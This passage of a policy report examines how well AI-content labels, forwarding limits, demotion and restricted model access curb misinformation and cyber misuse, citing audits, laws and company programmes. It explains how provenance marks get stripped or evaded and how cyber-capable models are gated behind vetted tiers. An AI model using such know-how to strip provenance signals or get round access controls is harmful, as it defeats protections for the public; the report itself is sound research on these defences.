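Most of these experiments took place between 2022 and 2025 and showed each person at most a handful of labels. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that labels may become less effective with repetition, as other research on warnings suggests. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same people for months on a platform where AI labels are common.

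## Whether labels reach the content that does harm

Researchers choose which posts to label in an experiment, but on a real platform, a person or software must first identify a post as AI-made. The poster may not want that to happen, and even a very persuasive label can't reduce the harm from a video that doesn't carry it.

### How a label gets onto a post

Most automatic labels depend on a provenance signal, which is machine-readable data that records where content came from. Four things have to happen:

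1. The AI tool adds a signal when it makes the image or video.
2. The signal survives editing, downloading and uploading.
3. The platform finds the signal, or its own software recognises the content as AI-made without one.
4. The platform shows the label where viewers will see it.

An uploader can bypass the first three steps by declaring that the content is AI-made.

Some signals are metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It adds a digital signature so that people can tell if the metadata has been altered. Other signals are invisible watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, which are patterns hidden in the picture itself.

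The first step fails when the tool adds no signal. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes tagging by AI companies as growing but limited, and most common for images. In March 2026 Indicator found that even Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai site. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can often just turn the marking off.

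Metadata is weakest at the second step. The signature makes a record hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that users can easily do so before posting. People also lose the record unintentionally when they take a screenshot. Platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), so a video that someone downloads from one app and posts on another may arrive with no record.

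Watermarks last longer. The same survey reports that SynthID's image watermark survives more than 99% of common edits, but concludes that no watermark is safe from a dedicated attacker with full access to the system. People can also put watermarks on real content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026) describes how someone can run a genuine photo through an AI tool and get it back unchanged except for the watermark. A platform might then label real evidence as AI-generated.

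At the third step, a platform has to look for the particular signal that a tool uses. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images from a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms also sometimes use such data internally without showing it to users.

### Testing the platforms

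In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this process on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals, and nobody had tried to remove the signals.

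The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. If we leave out the two files that had only a visible watermark, they labelled 34 of 52, or 65%. The table also shows how many of the AI labels in the researchers' wider sample of posts viewers could see without opening the description.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible at once | Must uploaders declare realistic AI content? |
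|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% | Video and audio, but not images |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% | Yes |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% | No |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% | Yes |

Most of these failures happened at the third step, since the content carried signals that the platforms could detect. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. But TikTok, which states that it reads Content Credentials, labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, although both contained them.

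The researchers then downloaded their posts and found that most of the signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently attached a new signal to the posts it had labelled.

#### Deepfakes already in circulation

The upload test is close to a best case, because the uploaders weren't hiding anything. To see what happens to other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for 15 words linked to elections, public security and similar risks (such as "war", "flood" and "trump") and for five words about AI. They collected 10,722 posts. Three of the researchers, all experienced with AI-made content, examined a random 500 by hand, 400 of them from the risk-related searches.

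They found 43 deepfakes among those 400 posts, including fabricated war footage and AI depictions of politicians. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, carried a label. The 14 include any labels that uploaders had added with the platform's own tool, so the platforms' software may have detected fewer than 14. With so few deepfakes, the margin of error on that 33% runs from about 20% to 48%.

The 59 deepfakes with view counts, some of which came from the AI-related searches, had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few posts received most of the views. Depending on which posts had labels, the labels could have covered well over or well under a third of the views.

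The 33% is a rough guide for other reasons too. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs, so they may have missed the most skilful fakes. Five posts that they hadn't classified as AI-made did have a platform label, so software sometimes detects AI content that experts can't. Platforms also remove or demote some fakes instead of labelling them. Nearly all the decisions about synthetic media that Instagram reported to an EU database between January 2025 and September 2026 were removals or demotions. The sample couldn't include posts that platforms had already deleted.

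Even a rough estimate of the share of false videos that labels reach matters for judging how much harm labels can prevent. In the invented example at the start, labels reached half of false videos and the net reduction in harm was 5%. If they reach a third and everything else stays the same, the net reduction falls below 2%, partly because more fakes go unlabelled and can benefit from looking authentic.

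### Earlier audits

Earlier audits also found large gaps, but they measured different things. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics looked at top search results on TikTok and Instagram. About half of the AI-made content on TikTok carried a label, compared with only three of 13 posts (23%) on Instagram. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that AI Forensics also counted AI hashtags in captions as labels, which their own study did not.

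Indicator ran two upload tests. In the first, published in October 2025, it posted 516 times on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools. In the second, in March 2026, it posted more than 200 new images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

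Indicator's first test measured cooperative uploads, while the 2026 deepfake figure covers posts by strangers, some of whom presumably wanted to deceive, so the fact that both rates are 33% is not evidence of no progress. Comparing upload tests with each other is fairer. In September 2026 Instagram labelled all five files from the three companies whose images it had mostly missed in March. The sample is small, and Indicator found that results also depended on the device used for uploading, but a change from 14% to five out of five is hard to put down to chance alone.

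### What the law requires, and of whom

Most of these audits took place before labelling became compulsory in the EU and California. The new duties fall on different companies at different steps.

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI generators | Add machine-readable marks to output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
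| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People and organisations that use AI professionally | Visibly label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with labels as one option | August 2023 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developers of public AI generators | Add hidden marks and offer a free checking tool | August 2026 |
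| California AI Transparency Act | Large platforms | Detect and display provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras and phones | Mark genuine recordings by default on new devices | 1 January 2028 |

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's marking rule. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a platform that only distributes other people's content has no labelling duty under the Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but a generator's mark achieves little if the platform ignores it.

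The Digital Services Act does apply to platforms. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the ways to reduce systemic risks, but doesn't require them. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that under later EU guidance, platforms are clearly expected to use these markings, especially around elections. They add that the guidance doesn't specify what a label should look like or which detection methods platforms should use.

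The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) is more direct. It will require large platforms to look for standard provenance data, show users what it reveals and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly stripping it. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. Unless a court blocks these duties on free-speech grounds, they will address several of the failures the audits found.

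In September, an amendment extended California's law to generators with fewer than a million monthly users and removed developers' duty to offer users a visible label, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Viewers will therefore depend even more on platforms to make hidden marks visible.

China's 2025 measures also require marking or traceability, according to *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026). But neither China nor the EU makes anyone test whether detection works equally well across languages, types of content and groups of people. A detector could therefore meet the rules while missing far more fakes in one language than in another.

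### The exemption for personal use

The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes visibly doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission gives the example of a family Christmas card, where requiring a label would be unreasonable. But its guidelines also exempt individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

An earlier draft of the guidelines was stricter. The German technology site heise's *AI Transparency* reported in May 2026 that private content distributed on social platforms would need a label if it could influence political opinion. Conventus Law described an example from the draft, a deepfake of a local mayor shared to criticise the mayor's policies. The final guidelines list social media deepfakes as exempt, without a condition about political influence.

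The exemption doesn't cover everyone who works alone. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a person who regularly makes money from the activity counts as a professional. Someone who earns advertising income from AI-made videos therefore has to label any deepfakes, but a volunteer who fakes a candidate's confession probably doesn't, at least under this Act. In both cases, the company that provides the generator must add a machine-readable mark.

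Even that mark may be missing if the volunteer uses an open-weight model. The guidelines apply the marking rule to complete open-source AI systems but not to open-source components, which can include the model itself. A person who downloads a model and builds a private tool around it may have no duty to mark or label anything. California tries to address this gap by barring websites from knowingly offering downloads of generators that don't add hidden marks, but users can still alter the software after downloading it.

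### Why deceivers are the least likely to label

Even if the law had no gaps, people who make deceptive fakes would still gain by removing any signal that the content is fake and not disclosing it themselves. Those who are anonymous or in another country may not worry much about a fine.

Even honest uploaders have some reason to avoid labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies in which AI-labelled content attracted less engagement. Their own audit is consistent with this, because labels were much more common on posts they found by searching for words such as "madewithai". People who advertise their use of AI are more likely to declare it and less likely to remove the signals.

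The overall labelling rate can be high even when little harmful content is labelled. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that honest uploaders make 80% of all AI videos and deceivers make the rest. If 60% of the honest videos and 10% of the deceptive ones carry labels, then labels cover half of all AI videos but only a tenth of the deceptive ones, which are the videos that a label meant to prevent deception needs to reach.

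One proposal is to treat missing signals as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* points out that this would deter people from removing signals only if genuine content carried them too. California is trying a similar approach, which the Assembly committee describes as labelling AI content "fake", labelling a large share of real content "real" and displaying both labels prominently. But the state's rule for cameras covers only devices first produced for sale there from 2028 onwards. For years afterwards, many genuine photos will have no signal because they come from older phones or somebody took a screenshot of them. A viewer who distrusted every unmarked image would reject a lot of real evidence.

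### Is coverage improving?

Supporters of labels can reply that the system is new and improving quickly. Indicator reports that platforms have already applied billions of AI labels, and that all but Instagram did better in its second test than in its first. All four platforms in the 2026 audit now add some labels automatically. On Instagram and TikTok, uploaders had added only about 40% of the labels, and the platforms had added most of the rest. By contrast, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 study of TikTok accounts that specialised in AI content, in which creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%.

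The share of posts with AI labels also rises steadily with the date of upload. Detection may be improving, but people may also be posting more AI content or declaring it more often. The audit took place in August and September, when the law still gave existing generators until December to start marking their output, so a repeat in 2027 might well find higher coverage. More companies are preparing to add marks, including to text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its Claude models.

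These improvements will probably help most with content whose makers leave the signals in place. That is still useful, because some of this content misleads people by accident, and a careless deceiver may not remove a watermark. Better marking also makes labeling ordinary AI content less work for platforms, which leaves them more time for difficult cases. But it won't help much with a fake whose maker used an unmarked tool or removed the signal.

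For those fakes, platforms need detectors that work without a signal. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and its share of labelled posts rose sharply among videos uploaded from July onwards. The timing suggests that the detector may have helped, although the audit can't separate its effect from other changes. Because such detectors can mistake real footage for AI, YouTube lets creators remove the labels this system adds, though not those based on more reliable signals. Creators who want to deceive viewers can use the same option to remove correct labels.

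## Whether slowing or demoting content reduces exposure and belief

A platform can make all videos harder to pass on even if it can't tell which ones are fake. WhatsApp can't read messages because they are end-to-end encrypted, so it limits how people forward them. Social networks also show prompts that make users pause, and they demote posts that fact-checkers or software have judged false. All three measures can reduce how many people see a post, but there is much less evidence that they change what people believe.

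### Limits on forwarding

Early versions of WhatsApp let people forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. The company began testing a lower limit in July 2018 and limited all users to five chats in January 2019, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). Messenger, which has the same owner, added a forwarding limit in 2020.

| Limit | Introduced | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
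| WhatsApp: five chats at once | January 2019 | Yes, as of 2025 |
| WhatsApp: one chat at a time for messages that people have already forwarded many times | April 2020 | Yes, as of 2025 |
| Messenger: five people or groups at once | September 2020 | Since July 2025, only for certain accounts, such as those that look like scammers |

A forwarding limit can stop some messages and only delay others. Suppose every forward reaches a group of 100 people, and 1% of them pass the message on to as many groups as the app allows. With a limit of five, each forwarder produces five more (5 × 100 × 0.01), so the message spreads rapidly. With a limit of one, each forwarder produces only one more, so the number of new forwarders stops growing. But if 10% of people pass the message on, each forwarder produces ten more even with a limit of one. These figures are invented, and real messages would spread a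 little more slowly because groups share members.

Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, found much the same pattern in a simulation based on real groups. They collected messages from 6,470 public groups that discussed politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked any two groups that shared a member. They then simulated a message spreading through these networks like a disease. Everyone in a group that received the message was exposed to it, and some of them forwarded it to other groups, up to the limit. Compared with the original limit of 256, low limits such as five delayed the spread by up to roughly a hundredfold, but a highly viral message still reached the whole network quickly.

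That last result follows partly from the basic model's assumptions that users never lose interest and that a message keeps spreading until there is no one left to reach. So the researchers also tested messages that expire. With a limit of five, a message that lasted 100 steps of the simulation still reached more than half of users.

The delay seems long enough to be useful in some countries but not in others. Melo and colleagues used the timing of real posts to convert steps into minutes. On that scale, the message reached 60% of users in the Indian groups within 200 minutes, but took about two days to reach half of users in Brazil and more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia. A fact-checker who needs a day or more could still do some good in Brazil, but would be far too late in India, where the researchers found more automated, spam-like posting. However, they studied only public groups,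 and most WhatsApp conversations are private.

#### What happened after the limits

WhatsApp reported in April 2020 that its earlier limits had cut total forwards by 25% worldwide. Two weeks after introducing the one-chat limit, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). But WhatsApp introduced that limit after forwarding surged early in the pandemic, and some of the surge might have faded anyway. Both figures also include all kinds of messages, such as prayers and jokes, so they don't measure how many fewer false ones people saw.

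Some evidence suggests that the one-chat limit affects harmful messages more than others. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) analysed more than five million messages that users in northern India donated in 2023 and 2024. People had forwarded only about 1.4% of the messages five or more times, so the limit does not affect most conversations. A professional fact-checker classified 2,019 heavily forwarded items and found misinformation in 401, about a fifth. More than half of the 2,019 items were harmless, such as greetings, adverts and religious messages. The harmful items had spread through longer chains and to more groups than the harmless ones, even with both limits in force.

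People can also get round WhatsApp's forwarding limits. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily share media beyond the permitted number of chats. WhatsApp had marked some items as "forwarded many times", but 59% of their duplicates lacked the mark. Saving a video and sending it as a new message probably restarts the count. AI tools make avoiding the limits even easier, because a user can generate a new version for each group.

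*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) reports that misinformation still goes viral on the app after fact-checkers have debunked it. The study is observational, so it can't show how much more would have spread without the limits.

Jahn and colleagues describe another simulation, by Jackson and co-authors, in which limits on how far or how widely people can forward messages improved the ratio of true to false ones. The model assumes that messages change a little each time somebody passes them on, as rumours do. Images usually travel through WhatsApp unaltered, so a limit would do less to improve the ratio of true to false images.

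Limits also inconvenience ordinary users. *Introducing a Forwarding Limit on Messenger* (Sullivan, 2020) called the limit "an effective way to slow the spread of viral misinformation". According to the 2025 update to the same page, people wanted to share with more friends at once, especially around holidays.

### Prompts that make people pause

A forwarding limit gives people time to reconsider largely as a side effect, whereas a prompt is meant to make them think. In 2020, Twitter introduced a prompt asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, and said that more people then opened the articles. Reading first may help when a headline misrepresents an accurate story. It helps less when the whole story is made up, and it doesn't help with a fake video that has no article attached.

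Accuracy prompts are better tested. They rest on the idea that people often share things they would recognise as doubtful if they stopped to consider them. In experiments by Pennycook and co-authors, which Jahn and colleagues summarise, participants who rated the accuracy of one headline before scrolling through an artificial news feed shared higher-quality content than those who hadn't rated one. In other experiments, people who had to explain why a headline was true or false became less likely to share false ones.

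Those results support the idea, but the participants had just done an unusual task in a study about news. A user who sees the same prompt every day may dismiss it without thinking, as many people do with cookie banners.

Twitter tried a stronger version around the 2020 US election. When users tried to retweet a post, a box invited them to add a comment first. Jahn and colleagues say this had limited success, and Twitter dropped it that December. They call another Twitter trial promising. It asked people to review replies in which software had detected harmful language, so it targeted abuse rather than falsehood.

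#### Friction with a lesson

Jahn and colleagues simulated a social network in which an obstacle stops users with probability *f* each time they are about to re-share something. Obstacles alone did not improve the average quality of posts. The researchers also tested a version in which a user who meets an obstacle learns from it with probability *ℓ*, and then chooses what to share by its quality instead of by how engaging it is.

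When obstacles were infrequent (*f* = 0.1) and users always learned from them (*ℓ* = 1), the average quality of posts rose by more than a third. The rise was smaller when the chance of learning was one half. More frequent obstacles did not raise quality further, because they also blocked good posts by users who had already learned. On this model, a platform should interrupt people rarely and teach them something when it does.

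The improvement was also limited. The rank correlation between a post's quality and its popularity peaked at 0.139, where 1 means better posts always spread further and 0 means there is no relationship.

The model in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that an obstacle can teach people to recognise quality, which is the assumption that most needs testing. The researchers suggest multiple-choice quizzes about a platform's community standards, and note that a Norwegian broadcaster has successfully used quizzes to check that readers understood an article before commenting. But knowing a platform's rules wouldn't help someone recognise a realistic deepfake. The paper still describes the field experiment as a proposal.

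### Demotion

Demotion reduces exposure directly, and also indirectly, because people who never see a post can't share it. Facebook claimed in 2018 that a false rating from its fact-checkers would cut a story's future reach by 80%. *Debunked Fake News Still Being Shared Despite Facebook’s Promises* (White, 2018) reports that Poynter, a journalism institute, set out to check how the policy was working on two sites known for false stories. *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu, 2018) cites a 2018 Poynter report that found little or no fall in Facebook engagement for two major fake-news sites since early 2016.

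One study tracked 570 sites that researchers and fact-checkers had identified as sources of false stories. Facebook engagement with these sites (likes, comments and shares) fell from about 200 million a month at the end of 2016 to about 70 million in mid-2018. Over the same period, Twitter shares of the same sites rose, while engagement with ordinary news sites stayed fairly stable on both platforms. This suggests that something specific to Facebook reduced the spread of false stories.

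The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from demotion, because Facebook had also blocked some advertising, removed accounts and added warnings. Some sites may also have changed their web addresses to avoid detection, which would make the drop look larger than it was. Allcott and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive.

Facebook preferred to cite a study in which the proportion of Americans who visited fake-news sites fell by 75% between the 2016 and 2018 elections (Lyons, 2018, *New Research Shows Facebook Making Strides Against False News*). But only the 2016 election was presidential, so people may have been less interested in political stories of any kind in 2018.

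A more direct study, *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, found that engagement per post fell significantly after a website or group had published two or more links that fact-checkers rated false. This is good evidence that the downranking penalty reduced reach. However, Facebook also changed its algorithm in ways that made news in general less visible between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), so a drop during those years could have nothing to do with a penalty.

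Even if demotion cuts a story's later views by roughly 80%, as Facebook says, it may prevent only a small share of all views. Suppose that three-quarters of the views come before the fact-check, much as most reposts on X came before a community note, and that the software finds half of the copies, which is an illustrative assumption. Demotion would then prevent 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%, of all views, close to the 8% that Cage and co-authors estimated for a fact-check in France. Speed and coverage make a large difference. If the same fact-check arrived after a quarter of the views and the software found every copy, demotion would prevent 60%.

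#### Repeat offenders

Most views of a false post may come before it is fact-checked, so it makes sense to demote accounts that have spread falsehoods before. In May 2021, Facebook began reducing the reach of everything posted by individual users who repeatedly share misinformation, according to its *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021). Meta still applies this penalty outside the United States.

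These penalties seem to work better on people who share falsehoods by mistake than on people who spread them deliberately. Emmanuel Vincent, who directs the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, told a conference in 2022 that some people who share misinformation by accident correct it. The pages and groups that spread it on a massive scale did not change, according to Rappler. Vincent thought Facebook's 90-day window for counting offences was much too short. Offenders can also make up for lost reach by posting more and gaining followers, as Jahn and colleagues note, or end the penalty by deleting the posts that triggered it.

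### Does seeing less change what people believe?

In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months during the 2020 US election. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. Yet the change had no significant effect on political polarisation or on any of the individual attitudes the researchers measured.

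In the experiment, removing reshares from people's feeds also left them knowing less about the news, because it removed accurate stories along with false ones. A companion experiment that showed some users posts in chronological order found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

In an experiment with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers reduced exposure to videos, images and audio because these carry much of the information on the platform, as CSMaP's *Reducing Exposure to Misinformation* explains. *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* reports that participants remembered significantly fewer of the false rumours in circulation, but were no better at judging what was true. The lack of improvement in judgement matches the null result on beliefs from Bergeron-Boutin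 and co-authors' experiment on Facebook and Instagram.

#### Hostile posts on X

One experiment found that demoting content changed people's feelings towards political opponents, but it did not measure belief in false claims. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in summer 2024 and had them install a browser extension. The extension reordered their X feeds as they loaded, so the experiment did not need X's cooperation.

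A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of the features counted as hostile. Feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds. Each group had a control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party and their emotions on scales from 0 to 100.

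| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth, surveyed within the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger, surveyed within the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, surveyed within the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Piccardi and colleagues compare a change of about two points in warmth to three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the confidence interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts is 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived.

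Participants are unlikely to have tailored their answers to please the researchers, since 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers also detected no significant change in time spent on the site, reposts or likes. If that holds at scale, a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much business.

This experiment may have found an effect where the Facebook ones did not because it demoted a narrower and more provocative kind of post. Removing every reshare also removes friendly and informative posts, which may cancel out the effect of removing provocative ones. Feelings about the other party may also change more easily than beliefs about facts, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the Facebook experiment found no effect on polarisation. An effect that appears within days of a change might also fade over three months.

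#### Why small effects on belief may not settle the matter

All these experiments changed only the participants' feeds. The participants' friends still saw the false stories and could mention them, and the people producing the stories had as much reason to do so as before. Demoting false stories for everyone on a platform could have a larger effect on beliefs.

Average beliefs are also a poor guide to some harms. Liu and colleagues describe how false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India and led to the deaths of more than two dozen people. A few people who believe a rumour for a few hours are enough to cause mob violence, so a delay might save lives even if it didn't change survey results.

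### Vaccine misinformation that came back

Demotion and removal reduce exposure only if people don't find the same material elsewhere. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people sometimes do find it elsewhere. In late 2020, as COVID-19 vaccines became available, Facebook went beyond labels and demotion and began removing false claims about vaccines. The researchers studied about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups between November 2019 and February 2022, using the posts from before the new policy to project what would have happened without it.

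The number of posts fell by 51% on anti-vaccine pages and by 63% in anti-vaccine groups. Engagement with the pages averaged 37% below the projection but returned to the expected range in about half of the months after the policy began. In the groups, engagement rose to 52% above the projection. Among the remaining posts on anti-vaccine pages, the share about supposed severe side effects and deaths was roughly four times the projection.

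These numbers give a rough estimate of the displacement term in the friction formula. If the missing posts would have attracted average engagement, about 27% of the blocked engagement came back on the pages (1 − 37 ÷ 51) and more than 100% came back in the groups.

Broniatowski and colleagues think that Facebook's design made this possible. The people who ran anti-vaccine pages linked to each other's pages, so followers who lost one page could find another. These links became rarer after the policy but returned to the expected level by June 2021. Several groups also posted the same material at almost the same time, often with links to YouTube and anti-vaccine websites. The remaining posts drew more "likes" and "love" reactions and fewer angry ones, which reportedly made Facebook's algorithm more likely to promote them.

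The policy may not have caused all of the rebound. The projection extended earlier trends into a period when vaccines became a major news story, and engagement with pro-vaccine groups also rose above its projection for part of 2021. Interest in anti-vaccine groups would therefore probably have grown somewhat without the policy. But growing interest doesn't explain the restored links between pages. The policy also seems to have caught legitimate material, since posts on pro-vaccine pages fell by 26%. Meta dropped its COVID-19 misinformation rules in the United States in 2023.

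Displacement is probably lower for posts that people come across by chance. Members of the anti-vaccine groups wanted the material and knew where to look for it. Someone who misses a fake disaster video because a platform ranked it lower has no reason to go looking for it. Demotion is also harder to notice than removal, so organisers have less warning that they need another way to reach people.

### Limits on mass-produced AI content

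Many people who post AI-made videos in bulk want advertising income rather than political influence, so payment may matter to them as much as reach. Johansson and colleagues class demonetisation, or withdrawing payment, as a way to slow misinformation because it makes misinformation less worthwhile to produce. AI strengthens the case for demonetisation in one respect. When a video costs almost nothing to make, even a tiny payment per view can be profitable, and a producer can replace each demoted video with many others.

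In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos don't qualify for a share of its advertising income. The rule applies whether or not the creator used AI, so YouTube doesn't need to prove how somebody made a video. The same month, Meta announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's content would reach fewer people and temporarily lose the ability to earn money. It said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025.

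That figure counts penalties and isn't limited to AI content. It doesn't show how many fewer AI-made videos people saw, or how many producers opened new accounts. A platform could find out by withdrawing payment from a random half of the accounts its software flags, then comparing how much each half uploads and how many views it gets. Even if payment limits greatly reduced the total, they would do little to stop someone who makes fakes to swing an election and doesn't expect the platform to pay for them.

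## Whether restricted access keeps cyber capabilities from attackers

A label or prompt on social media can reach people who don't want to spread lies. In cyber misuse, the user of the AI system may be the attacker, so disclosure can help only defenders, meaning the maintainers who can repair the software and the firms and people an attacker might target. Friction can hinder attackers directly, but only if the developer can tell them apart from defenders, and both groups often ask for the same thing. For example, a criminal and a hired security tester both want to know whether a flaw lets someone into a system.

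AI developers have mostly responded by restricting who can use their strongest models for cyber work. How much this protects anyone depends on how soon attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere and how much defenders fix in the meantime.

### Staged release, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI made staged release well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first and released larger ones over the next nine months. When it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. We can't tell from this whether the delay helped, because the model may have been too weak to do much damage.

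Seven years later the danger was much better documented. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When Anthropic announced the project in April, it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not release the model to the public. It wanted these organisations to fix flaws before other AI developers had similar models. In June it added about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

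Access then widened in steps. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use with deliberately conservative safeguards that might also route some legitimate security work away from the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In October, Anthropic moved its Glasswing partners into a broader scheme with three levels of access, open to qualifying security professionals, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI planned a similar split for its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that the company would release the model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

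Anthropic went further on 30 November, pausing the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He may extend it in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

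A pause on general release can still let vetted defenders use a new model before attackers do, while a training delay postpones the model for everybody. The delay helps defenders only if they use the extra weeks to fix vulnerabilities. Neither measure binds Anthropic's competitors.

### How OpenAI decides who gets access

Staged release controls when people get a model, while capability gating controls what each of them can do with it. The most fully described example is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of a product called Daybreak. OpenAI calls it an "identity and trust-based framework". In outline, it works like this:

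1. An applicant proves his identity or, for a company, describes its security work. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI doesn't offer the scheme in every region.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and approves it for one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red, which is for organisations, adds specialised models that can test whether a flaw is exploitable.
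3. Individual users protect their accounts with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply or lose access.
4. The approved user switches the reduced refusals on when he needs them. They are off by default, and the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval.
5. OpenAI monitors what approved users do and can withdraw their access.

The tiers greatly affect what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them in its ordinary version and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filters for Blue users changed almost nothing, so most of the barrier to these requests is in the model's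 own training.

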